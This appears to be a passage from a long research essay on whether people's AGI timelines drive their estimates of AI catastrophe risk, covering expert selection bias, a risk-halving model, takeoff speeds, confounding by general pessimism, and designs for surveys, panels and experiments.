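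A newer and smaller study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found a similar tilt. In its sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Experts from outside the industry appeared less often, typically as sceptics or contrarians. If people in the industry are more likely than others to expect AI soon and feel calm about it, this tilt would make short-timeline optimists overrepresented among the people quoted.

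The tone of news coverage may have the opposite effect. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI leans towards cautionary stories, though much of the difference from other regions reflects a general negativity in North American news. Reporters writing a cautionary story have reason to quote a frightened expert, especially one from the industry, such as Hinton.

None of these studies recorded when the experts expected AGI or how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so we can't get the four fame rates from them. The case that selection distorts the link is strongest when people pick examples for an argument, because they deliberately look for particular combinations of timeline and catastrophe estimate. Critics of the link collect people who break the pattern and defenders collect people who fit it, so their lists will be biased in opposite directions.

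### What famous people leave unsaid

Even a complete list of famous people in AI would lack forecasts for many of them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks how researchers' forecasts changed between 2023 and 2026, says that most conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them. The tracker includes a few famous names, such as the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but consists largely of people who forecast AI in detail. That makes it more precise than a collection of interviews but no more representative, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to publish a careful forecast, let alone update it.

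Famous people's public statements may also differ from their beliefs. A chief executive who privately sees a 20% chance of catastrophe may say only that the technology needs care, out of concern for how investors and regulators would react. Exaggerating the danger can also be useful, since a product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful. A researcher who thinks the risk is 60% might say 20% to avoid sounding like a crank. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media attention do best by claiming to know more than they do, so famous people may express more certainty than they have.

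Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their respondents also select themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with two researchers who had declined to take part in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some assumed machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

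Refusals like Mitchell's probably distort the measured link very little, because having a full inbox has little to do with a person's AI timeline. Refusals like Dietterich's could distort it more. If half of the calm people with long timelines in the example population declined for such reasons, and everyone else answered, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.24.

That error is still much smaller than the reversal among the 38 famous people. The survey team also chose whom to invite without knowing their views, and could count how many didn't reply.

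### Whether famous people know more

Some famous people are better informed about AI than the public, which is a fair reason to take their forecasts seriously. The head of an AI company has seen unreleased models, and a leading researcher understands how they work. Tetlock's results suggest some caution, though, because neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones. In their Cato Unbound essay, Gardner and Tetlock judge that expertise adds very little to political and economic forecasts beyond what an attentive reader of good newspapers knows. AI may be different, since a company's unreleased models are direct evidence of how fast the technology is moving. But those models are probably better evidence about when advanced AI will arrive than about whether society will cope with it.

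Knowing more about AI makes a person more likely to be right, but the causal account is about how people come to hold their views, whether or not those views are right. Astronomers are the best people to ask when the next eclipse will be, but a panel of famous astronomers would be a poor choice for finding out whether expecting an eclipse makes people nervous.

Experts may connect timelines and danger more carefully than the public does, so the claim could be limited to well-informed people. The right sample would then be well-informed people in general, most of whom aren't famous. In the Reuters Institute's data, 62% of the most-cited AI academics in Britain and 56% of those in the United States had no news mentions.

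## How a person's other premises change the effect of timelines

Two well-informed people can expect AGI in the same year and disagree enormously about the danger. To get from a date to a risk estimate, a person also needs beliefs about at least five other things:

- *How hard alignment is.* Someone who thinks it will be easy to get AI to pursue the goals people intend has little reason to fear any date.
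- *How fast safety work reduces the risk.* An extra decade is valuable only if researchers learn something useful in it.
- *Takeoff speed.* As Cotra argues, AGI in 2028 is much less frightening to someone who expects ordinary technical progress afterwards.
- *How well institutions respond.* Companies might slow down when they see warning signs, or governments might make them.
- *Whether AI could overpower people at all.* Some people think that even a hostile and very intelligent AI would find it extremely hard to defeat humanity.

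These premises affect both how high a person's risk estimate is and how much it changes when their timeline changes. The causal account is about the second effect.

### A model with a halving time

Let d be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if it arrived today, t the number of years until it arrives, and h the number of years in which preparation halves the risk. Then:

risk given arrival = d × 2^(−t/h)

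If preparation halves the risk every 20 years, for example, a starting risk of 40% falls to 20% after 20 years and to 10% after 40. The formula assumes that AI arrives, so it doesn't include a deadline such as 2100. The difficulty of alignment affects both d and h. Takeoff speed and AI's ability to overpower people mainly affect d, while a good institutional response could lower either.

The table applies the formula to three invented people. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

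| View | d | h | Risk if AI arrives in 5 years | Risk if AI arrives in 40 years | Effect of the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard but solvable | 40% | 20 years | 34% | 10% | +24 points |
| AI could hardly ever overpower people | 1% | 20 years | 0.8% | 0.25% | +0.6 points |
| Alignment is close to impossible | 95% | 400 years | 94% | 89% | +5.5 points |

All three people fit the causal account, because each would give a higher estimate if they expected AI sooner. Two of them can still look like exceptions. Suppose the person who doubts that AI could overpower anyone expects it in 5 years, and the person who thinks alignment is close to impossible expects it in 40. The first is then a short-timeline optimist with an estimate of 0.8%, and the second is a long-timeline pessimist with an estimate of 89%. Almost all of that gap comes from their other premises and would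 remain if they agreed on the date.

In the earlier table of five people, the effects of the date were simply invented. Here they follow from what each person believes.

The size of the date's effect on the optimist depends on how one measures it. Moving AI's arrival from 40 years away to 5 raises the optimist's estimate by only 0.6 percentage points, but multiplies it by 3.4. The estimate of the person who thinks alignment is hard but solvable rises by the same factor. An ordinary correlation between dates and percentages would barely reflect the change in the optimist's estimate, so a survey of optimists could easily miss a real effect.

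The date matters most to people who think safety research works at a moderate pace. Take three people who all start from a risk of 40%:

- If preparation halves the risk every year, the risk is about 1% after 5 years and practically zero after 40. An early date adds only about one point.
- If preparation halves the risk every 12 years, the risk is 30% after 5 years and 4% after 40. An early date adds 26 points, which is close to the most it can add for these two dates.
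- If preparation halves the risk every 400 years, the risk is still 37% after 40 years. An early date adds about two points.

People with great faith in safety research and people with none should therefore both be fairly indifferent to timelines. Bostrom (2026) uses the same kind of formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to work out how long humanity should wait before launching a superintelligent AI, and finds a similar pattern. Long waits are worthwhile only if the initial risk is very high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow, since fast research needs only a short wait and slow research achieves little even in a long one.

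To learn how Kurzweil's early date for AGI affects his risk estimate, we should compare him with someone who shares his other premises but expects AGI decades later. We learn very little from comparing him with Ord, because the two probably disagree about much more than the date.

### How much safety extra years buy

McAleese offers a fuller model, with an explicit guess for each quantity. McAleese thinks a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is a compromise between Ord's 10% and the risk with no alignment work at all, which might be 90% or higher. Ord's figure is too low for an AI built in 2022 because it already allows for a serious effort to prevent disaster, and researchers had done little alignment work by then.

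McAleese then guesses that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, so that solving the problem would take about fifty years. The rate might not be constant. Researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress, but the field is growing, and its work should become more relevant as researchers experiment on systems that resemble the final one. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

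In McAleese's model, the risk is 45% if superintelligence arrives five years after 2022 and 10% if it arrives forty years after. If the halving formula also starts at 50% and halves the risk every 20 years, it gives 42% and 12.5%. The choice between a straight line and a curve therefore makes little difference over this period, and the guesses about the starting risk and the rate of progress matter far more.

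McAleese also describes ways delay could make AI itself more dangerous. Computers keep getting cheaper, so if superintelligence arrives later, more groups may be able to afford it, including small teams with no safety staff. A war between major powers in the meantime could make it harder for countries to cooperate on safety. Someone who worries mostly about these problems could think a late arrival is no safer than an early one.

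Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces danger. Everyone's value of h is therefore a guess, and the guesses can differ enormously. Gan models an AI company from the moment AI can fully automate software engineering. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and safety research. Gan chose the model's numbers to match judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company develops AI at full speed. With these numbers, devoting all the company's computing power to safety research would halve the danger about every three months.

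At that rate, the company could achieve in under a year what takes forty years in McAleese's model. The two models don't necessarily conflict, since McAleese considers the decades before superintelligence and Gan considers the last couple of years, when AI itself can help with the research. But someone who believes both would have little reason to care whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070, and would care much more about whether its developers pause for a year shortly before superintelligence.

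Bostrom also thinks that time is most valuable once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system and use its abilities in their work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The plans differ mainly in how much political will there is and how much time it provides. Someone who expects governments to secure those ten years could think that AGI is technically possible by 2030 and still be fairly calm.

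The date may still matter indirectly, by affecting how institutions respond. Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research and no binding international agreement if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. By 2035, governments and companies would have had years to get used to AI at roughly its January 2026 level. But Forethought also expects people who work on AI safety to have less influence over the leading developers by then, especially if a government takes over the work or the lead passes to China. So a person's view of institutions could make an early date look either worse or better.

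### When an earlier date lowers the estimate

The halving formula holds d and h fixed while the date changes. In practice, whatever persuades someone that AGI is coming sooner may also change their other premises, and the net effect can be a lower risk estimate.

Takeoff speed is the best-known example. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, because someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that weaker AI would already transform the world. According to Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, Christiano seems to think that short timelines and fast takeoffs tend not to go together. In a comment on the AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, explains that useful AI appears earlier in a slow takeoff and speeds up research, so AGI arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

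Suppose someone thinks the starting risk is 40% with a fast takeoff and 10% with a slow one, and that preparation halves the risk every 20 years. At first they expect AGI in 40 years and a fast takeoff, so their estimate is 10%. Then they see AI already speeding up research, and come to expect AGI in 5 years with a slow takeoff. Their estimate falls to about 8%, although they now expect AGI 35 years sooner. The slower takeoff lowers the risk by more than the shorter wait raises it.

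Kokotajlo thinks the relationship is usually the opposite, because if AGI is hard to build, it will both arrive late and develop slowly. Forethought also gives this reason, and Kokotajlo believes it outweighs the effect of useful early AI. He also recalls Christiano saying that if AGI arrived by 2030, the takeoff would probably be extremely fast. If his memory is right, Heninger's summary overstates the disagreement, and Christiano isn't a good example of someone who finds early dates reassuring overall.

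Kokotajlo and Christiano can agree about the mechanism because a slow takeoff can *cause* AGI to arrive earlier, while an early arrival is still *evidence* of a fast takeoff. How a person's risk estimate changes therefore depends on why their date moved. News that AI is already speeding up research might suggest a gradual takeoff, but news that AGI needs much less computing power than people thought suggests a sudden one and should be more frightening.

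A slow takeoff also has its own dangers. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends only on how much stronger it is. Slowing development adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety researchers make good use of the time.

Someone who accepts Forethought's counterargument that today's methods are unusually safe could also find early dates reassuring, because AGI that comes soon will probably come from those methods.

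### A general mood of doom

The link could also come from a third factor that affects both dates and risk estimates, which statisticians call confounding.

In his post for AI Impacts, Heninger suggested that this factor might be a general sense of doom. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet). Heninger found this backwards, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in alternatives. He guessed that the experts had first decided how doomed the world was and then answered each question accordingly.

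Heninger wondered whether people who work on AI safety do the same. He listed nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it would be to enforce good rules on AI research. Some of the answers ought to be correlated, because one belief supports another, but pessimism about all nine would suggest a shared mood. He had a vague impression that many people's answers were correlated, but said he had no good evidence.

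He did look at three pairs of answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and none looked correlated. One pair was nearly a direct check of the link, since it compared the probability that humanity goes extinct from losing control of human-level AI with the probability that such AI arrives within ten years. The lack of a visible correlation therefore counts against the link among these researchers as well as against a general mood.

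This is weak evidence, though. Heninger called these spot checks and gave no correlation coefficients, and a correlation as weak as the safety leaders' −0.25 is hard to see by eye. He also thought the survey was probably the wrong place to look, because most machine learning researchers aren't safety researchers. He couldn't tell whether they had thought about each question separately or had no clear view of the subject.

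There is better evidence of a general level of worry among the public. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey that asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, as varied as AI-written school assignments, lost jobs, armed drones and superintelligence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

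Part of that pattern may arise because every question used the same scale, and some people choose the high end of any scale. More importantly, the survey had no question about when people expected advanced AI. It is therefore good evidence that worries about AI cluster together, but no evidence that a worried mood makes people expect AI sooner.

Kokotajlo replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speeds and risk estimates should be heavily correlated, since a short timeline and a fast takeoff both leave the world less time to prepare. He was a little surprised that people's views weren't more correlated. This is a strong objection to treating any correlation between these beliefs as a sign of bias, but it doesn't rule bias out, because a sensible argument and a gloomy mood would both produce the same correlation.

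Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, suggested where the two explanations differ. Someone who thinks that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning has a reason to expect AGI soon, a fast takeoff, and great difficulty in solving alignment in time. But that belief doesn't explain why the same people are often sure that minor AI disasters would never change anyone's behaviour, or that somebody would invest heavily in AGI even if others made a serious effort to stop them. Kokotajlo agreed that such beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines, and that measuring the correlation would be a good way to find out how much bias there is.

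The commenter leogao, a self-described short-timeline pessimist, said that his answers to most of Heninger's questions were correlated because they came from one underlying model of how AI works. But he didn't expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard, and he thought that designing good rules for AI research would be relatively easy if one ignored the problem of implementing them. General pessimism would not obviously explain these two less gloomy answers, although he was choosing his words in a discussion about whether people like him are biased.

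A shared mood could also create exceptions to the link. In Heninger's idea, an early date is gloomy, but this holds only for someone who dreads what comes next. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, so 2029 is good news to him. A hopeful temperament could therefore lead him to both an early date and a low risk estimate, while a fearful temperament could lead someone else to an early date and a high risk estimate. If many people were like Kurzweil, temperament could hide a real effect of timelines on fear.

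### Reading a person's stated reasons

People's explanations for their risk estimates are useful, but people often form an opinion first and find arguments for it later without noticing. For example, someone who has felt uneasy about AI since childhood may sincerely attribute their worry to short timelines, and an AI company employee may sincerely say that alignment is going well.

A preferred policy can have the same effect. One reader of Heninger's post suggested that the climate experts opposed geoengineering because they saw it as a rival to cutting emissions, which they already favoured. In AI, someone who wants governments to halt development has a motive to emphasise both early dates and great danger, while someone raising money for an AI company has a motive to emphasise early dates and play down the danger. This may partly explain why Field's respondents who wanted AGI built soon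 were less worried about it, although they could equally have wanted it soon because they weren't worried.

Eagerness to build AI also doesn't always mean that a person thinks the risk is low. Bostrom's simplest timing model counts only the remaining years of life of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the current risk is 40% and halves every 20 years, launching immediately is narrowly the best choice in that model. Someone with those premises could publicly demand faster progress while privately expecting a 40% chance of disaster.

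The best sign that a stated reason matters is that the person's estimate changes when the reason does. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one worried participant halved their estimate, partly because public concern was growing, so the response of institutions and the public seems to have been one of their premises. If a person says they are afraid because AGI is three years away, but is just as afraid after moving the date back by ten years, the short timeline probably wasn't the main reason.

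It also helps if people publish enough of their reasoning for others to check whether it leads to their conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the output of a mathematical model separately from two forecasters' own adjustments to it. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for AI that can fully automate coding. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point from 43% to 60%, partly because the model left out the automation of hardware research and production.

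Kokotajlo reported that he had lengthened his timeline because he mostly trusted the model, even though it clashed with his own sense that AI was moving faster. People are unlikely to rationalise their way to a conclusion that goes against their own intuition. But many of the model's inputs are themselves intuitive guesses, so a forecaster's hopes and fears could still affect the result. Both sets of adjustments concern dates and takeoff speed, so checking a risk estimate in the same way would also require the person's starting risk and halving time, which hardly anyone gives.

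## Studies that would test whether timelines drive risk estimates

People rarely publish a starting risk and a halving time, but researchers can ask for them, along with a date and a risk estimate. How well the answers test whether timelines drive risk estimates depends mostly on why participants' timelines differ. In an ordinary survey, the reasons people hold different timelines may also affect their risk estimates. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers create the difference in timelines at random.

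### One survey of many people

The simplest study is a one-time survey that asks a defined group when they expect AI to reach a stated level and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The researchers should choose the group without regard to its members' views on either question, for example by inviting everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year.

About 123 people would give such a survey an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard approximation is:

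people needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, converts the correlation r to a scale on which sampling error is about the same for any correlation. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would require only 29 people, while detecting one of 0.1 would require 783. With 59 people, the survey of safety leaders had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, so its failure to rule out zero is only weak evidence against the link.

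A larger sample doesn't remove confounding. In the earlier example, general pessimism has a correlation of 0.5 with both early dates and high risk estimates, and nothing else connects the two. A survey of 100,000 people would measure the resulting correlation of 0.25 to within about 0.006, even though timelines have no effect on risk estimates in this example.

Researchers can adjust for pessimism, but they will measure it imperfectly. If 30% of the variation in their pessimism score is noise, a correlation of about 0.09 between timelines and risk estimates will remain after the adjustment, even if timelines have no effect on those estimates. This correlation probably wouldn't be statistically significant in a survey of 123 people, but it would have an 80% chance of being significant in a survey of 950. Researchers who run the larger survey are therefore more likely to report an effect that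 doesn't exist.

The questions about people's other premises also need careful wording. The answer to "Will researchers know how to control AGI in time?" depends on when AGI arrives. If early dates raise people's risk estimates by making them doubt that researchers will be ready, adjusting for this answer would remove the effect the survey is meant to measure. Better questions would ask how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived today, and how likely it would be after ten more years of preparation. Someone who answers 40% and 28% has a halving time of about 20 years.

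These two answers would also allow a sharper test. In the halving model, the date strongly affects the risk estimates of people who think preparation works at a moderate pace, but hardly affects those of people who think it is useless. A link mainly among the first group would be better evidence for the causal account than the same correlation spread evenly over everyone, because there is no obvious reason why general pessimism would produce a link in only that group. An equally strong link among people who think preparation is useless would count against the account.

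A question about supervolcanoes would also be a useful check, because AGI's arrival date has no bearing on whether one erupts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest from which Rosenberg and colleagues later drew their sceptics, asked forecasters about several kinds of disaster. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. Some of that may be sensible, since AI could help someone make a pathogen. But if people with early AGI dates also give unusually high estimates for supervolcanoes, a habit of giving high numbers probably explains part of the link between timelines and AI risk estimates.

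The tournament's results are consistent with a link between timelines and risk estimates, but only at the level of groups. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and described the AI results in a post written with Rose Hadshar. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, and the superforecasters also tended to be more sceptical of fast progress. It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from this that the individuals who expected advanced AI soonest were the most worried.

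### Asking people to suppose a date

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of comparing different people, because the same person, with the same temperament, answers for more than one situation. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They also asked participants to suppose that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in some year by then. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered, although only 21 of the experts had an earlier forecast to compare.

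| Probability of human extinction | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, supposing nothing | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, supposing 15% growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, supposing 15% growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar and the institute conclude that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, from 0.225% to 1%, when they supposed AGI by 2070. The experts' estimates tripled. At least three factors other than earlier timelines could explain much or all of the increase, so it does not prove that earlier timelines raise risk estimates.

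The tournament asked for the probability that *AI* would cause extinction or cut the population below 5,000, while the follow-up asked for the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause. Participants may well have assumed that the follow-up meant extinction from AI, since they had just supposed that AGI existed. But during the tournament the median superforecaster had put the risk of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%, the same figure that superforecasters gave after supposing AGI. If they took the follow-up literally, supposing AGI may not have raised their estimates at all. The comparison is a little rough, because not every superforecaster in the tournament answered the follow-up.

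Another explanation is that the estimates rose because forecasters were assuming AGI had arrived, not because it had arrived early. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, so assuming its arrival made it 7.7 times as likely. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, and that AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk should rise from 0.225% to about 1.7%. The actual rise was smaller, so the superforecasters could have raised their estimates without thinking early AGI more dangerous than late AGI.

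The last is exposure, the number of years between AGI's arrival and the deadline. Suppose someone thinks AGI carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year it exists. They should estimate a 6.8% risk by 2100 if it arrives in 2030, and 3.9% if it arrives in 2060. The yearly risk is the same in both cases, but early arrival gives a disaster more years in which to happen. The superforecasters may have reasoned roughly this way, because their estimates tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, which suggests that they expect most of the danger soon after AGI arrives.

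A better pair of questions would specify the year of arrival and allow the same number of years afterwards:

- Suppose AGI first exists in 2030. What is the probability that it causes human extinction by 2060?
- Suppose AGI first exists in 2060. What is the probability that it causes human extinction by 2090?

Someone who answers 20% for 2030 and 10% for the later date thinks that early arrival makes AGI itself more dangerous. Identical answers would mean that only arrival and exposure connect this person's date with their estimate, and a lower answer for 2030 would mean that they find early arrival reassuring. If most people in a large sample gave identical answers, or lower ones for 2030, that would be strong evidence against the causal account, though a near date might still frighten people in a way that disappears when they reason about it.

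The questions should also give a reason for the date, or people will invent one of their own. The later question could say that developers used the same methods but had to wait thirty years for enough electricity and chips. Half the participants should see only the 2030 question and the rest only the 2060 one, because people who see both may feel expected to give different answers.

Experts have already come close to answering these questions, in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity was higher in a world of rapid progress, whatever the deadline:

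| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Whether AGI arrives this century explains much less of the difference here than it could in the tournament, because these experts mostly expect that it will. In spring 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the chance were still 80% after a slow start, and AGI were equally dangerous whenever it came, a 10% risk in the rapid world would imply about 8% in the slow one. The experts gave 2%. For arrival to explain the whole gap, they would have to think AGI had only about a one in five chance of arriving this century after a slow start. That is hard to reconcile with their dates, since even assuming the panel agrees before 2100, the median expert saw only a one in four chance of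 agreement by 2039. Longer exposure to AGI in the rapid world would explain some more of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The panellists' written reasons support the same conclusion. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill so many people, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

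This is the best available evidence that informed people think AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, not just more likely to arrive before a deadline. But the rapid scenario combines an early date with fast progress. Someone who gives 10% because they fear the speed could give the same estimate if equally rapid progress began in 2060.

Even a clear result would not settle how much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from timelines. If every safety leader put the risk at 20% for arrival in 2030 and 10% for arrival in 2060, their estimates would fall by about a third of a percentage point per year. The middle half of the safety leaders' dates spanned only five years, which would produce a difference of less than two points, while the middle half of their risk estimates spanned 36 points.

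Supposing that something will happen is different from believing it, and people may be bad at predicting how they would react. Researchers can check this when the supposed event takes place. In a study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if language models achieved certain test results in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, which rose to 1.5% for some of the results. The institute also reported that the experts were underestimating what language models could already do. Researchers could show the same experts any of those results that models have since achieved and ask for the risk again. If the experts now gave about 1.5%, conditional forecasts would look like a good guide to how people change their minds, but if they stayed at 0.3%, risk forecasts that suppose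 AGI in 2030 or 2060 would deserve much less trust.

The biological study also gave a date for both the AI ability and the harm, which is worth copying. To test whether earlier timing changes the risk estimate, it would need a companion question about the same test results in 2032 and an epidemic in 2034, which would give society six more years to prepare.

### Following the same people over time

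A panel study asks the same people the same questions more than once. Researchers can then check whether the people whose dates moved furthest also changed their risk estimates most:

change in risk estimate = a + b × (years by which the date moved earlier) + everything else

The number a is the average change among people whose dates didn't move. If frightening news raises everyone's estimate by two points, a includes those two points. The number b is the extra change for each year someone's date moved earlier. A positive b would support the causal account, and a b near zero would count against it, provided that people's dates had really moved.

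The panel's advantage is that it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If someone is equally pessimistic in both rounds, the effect of that pessimism cancels out when researchers subtract one answer from the other. The same is true of education, profession and anything else that stays the same.

Comparing surveys of different people can't show whether timelines drive risk estimates. AI researchers' median date moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Even if the average risk estimate had risen at the same time, nobody could tell whether it rose among the people whose dates had moved.

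The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the obvious source for b, since it surveys its members every month and should run for three years, but it has not yet published the necessary data. The Forecasting Research Institute matched answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, but the question it repeated was about the size of AI's impact by 2040, not about catastrophe.

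Participants answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Predicting a higher level by 2040 is much like predicting an earlier timeline, since it means expecting more change by a fixed date. But the scale measures the size of the change and not whether it will be good, so someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everybody could both choose level 10.

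Matching the panel's 2026 answers about AGI dates and catastrophe would give only a cross-section, but asking both questions again a year later would make it possible to estimate b. General questions about whether AI will be good or bad would be a poor substitute for a risk estimate. Superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts). Yet they also gave a higher median probability of a major AI accident or attack by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (70%, compared with 62% for experts).

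The panel's AGI question is also flawed for this purpose because it asks when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it might answer 2036. Questions about what other people will say are also easy to misread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the institute revised an earlier report on the panel because of an error involving this kind of framing.

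Random variation in people's answers distorts results more in a panel than in a single survey. Suppose that 80% of the variation in people's stated dates reflects real differences of opinion, 20% is noise, and real opinions have a correlation of 0.9 between rounds. Only about 29% of the variation in the *changes* between rounds is then real, because subtracting one answer from the other removes most of the stable opinion and none of the noise. The estimate of b would shrink to about 29% of its true value, so a panel could easily miss a real effect.

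The matched panellists' answers about impact may well have contained a good deal of such noise. Over the nine months between the two rounds, the average rose, but 11% of the participants moved down by more than one level, compared with 15% who moved up by more than one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning one panel repeatedly may help to separate real updating from noise. A third round would be especially useful because real changes of mind, unlike noise, usually last.

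### News that moves both beliefs

Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't remove the influence of news. In May 2026, while the panel was answering questions about AGI dates, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its test of how long a software task AI can complete. Mythos succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The median expert on the panel had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, so AI had almost reached that level with more than seven months left, which was a reason to shorten timelines.

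But Anthropic had also chosen to withhold Mythos. When the panel considered whether governments would restrict AI releases, some members took Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous, while others argued that voluntary restraint could substitute for government action. Mythos therefore gave panellists evidence about how fast AI is improving, how dangerous it already is and how carefully developers behave. Panellists who followed the story closely might have shortened their timelines and raised their risk estimates more than panellists who didn't. This would give a positive b even if no one's change in timeline had affected their risk estimate.

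Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people what changed their minds and by measuring their other premises in every round. If b disappears once they control for changes in how dangerous people think current AI is, shorter or longer timelines probably didn't cause the change in risk estimates. Researchers can also check which changes first. If timelines tend to shorten in one round and risk estimates rise in the next, fear is less likely to be what shortened the timelines. But people often revise both within a day of the same news, and monthly surveys can't show the order in those cases.

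Surprising news during a survey creates a small natural experiment. The METR result came out on 8 May, while a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May was still open. If people who answered in the last few days gave earlier AGI dates than those who answered just before 8 May, the news may have changed their estimates. But the survey didn't ask about catastrophe, and people who answer at the last minute may differ from the rest. A survey that asked about both AGI dates and catastrophe, and was open for longer before and after the surprise, would be more useful. It still couldn't separate the effect of a revised AGI date on risk estimates from the effect of everything else in the news.

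Individual changes of mind have the same weakness and are usually less well documented. In 2023 Hinton changed his view of computer models as well as his timeline. Ord's median timeline has shortened by decades since 2020, but there is no equally recent risk estimate to compare it with. Kokotajlo's move to a longer timeline in 2025 is especially informative, because the news at the time gave people plenty of reasons to shorten theirs. If shorter timelines raise risk estimates, his estimate should have fallen. Testing this would require his risk estimates from shortly before and shortly after the change.

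### Giving people dates at random

An experiment randomly assigns people to read different forecasts, so temperament and outside news should be about the same in every group. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the closest experiment so far, dividing 2,440 US adults at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no timeline.

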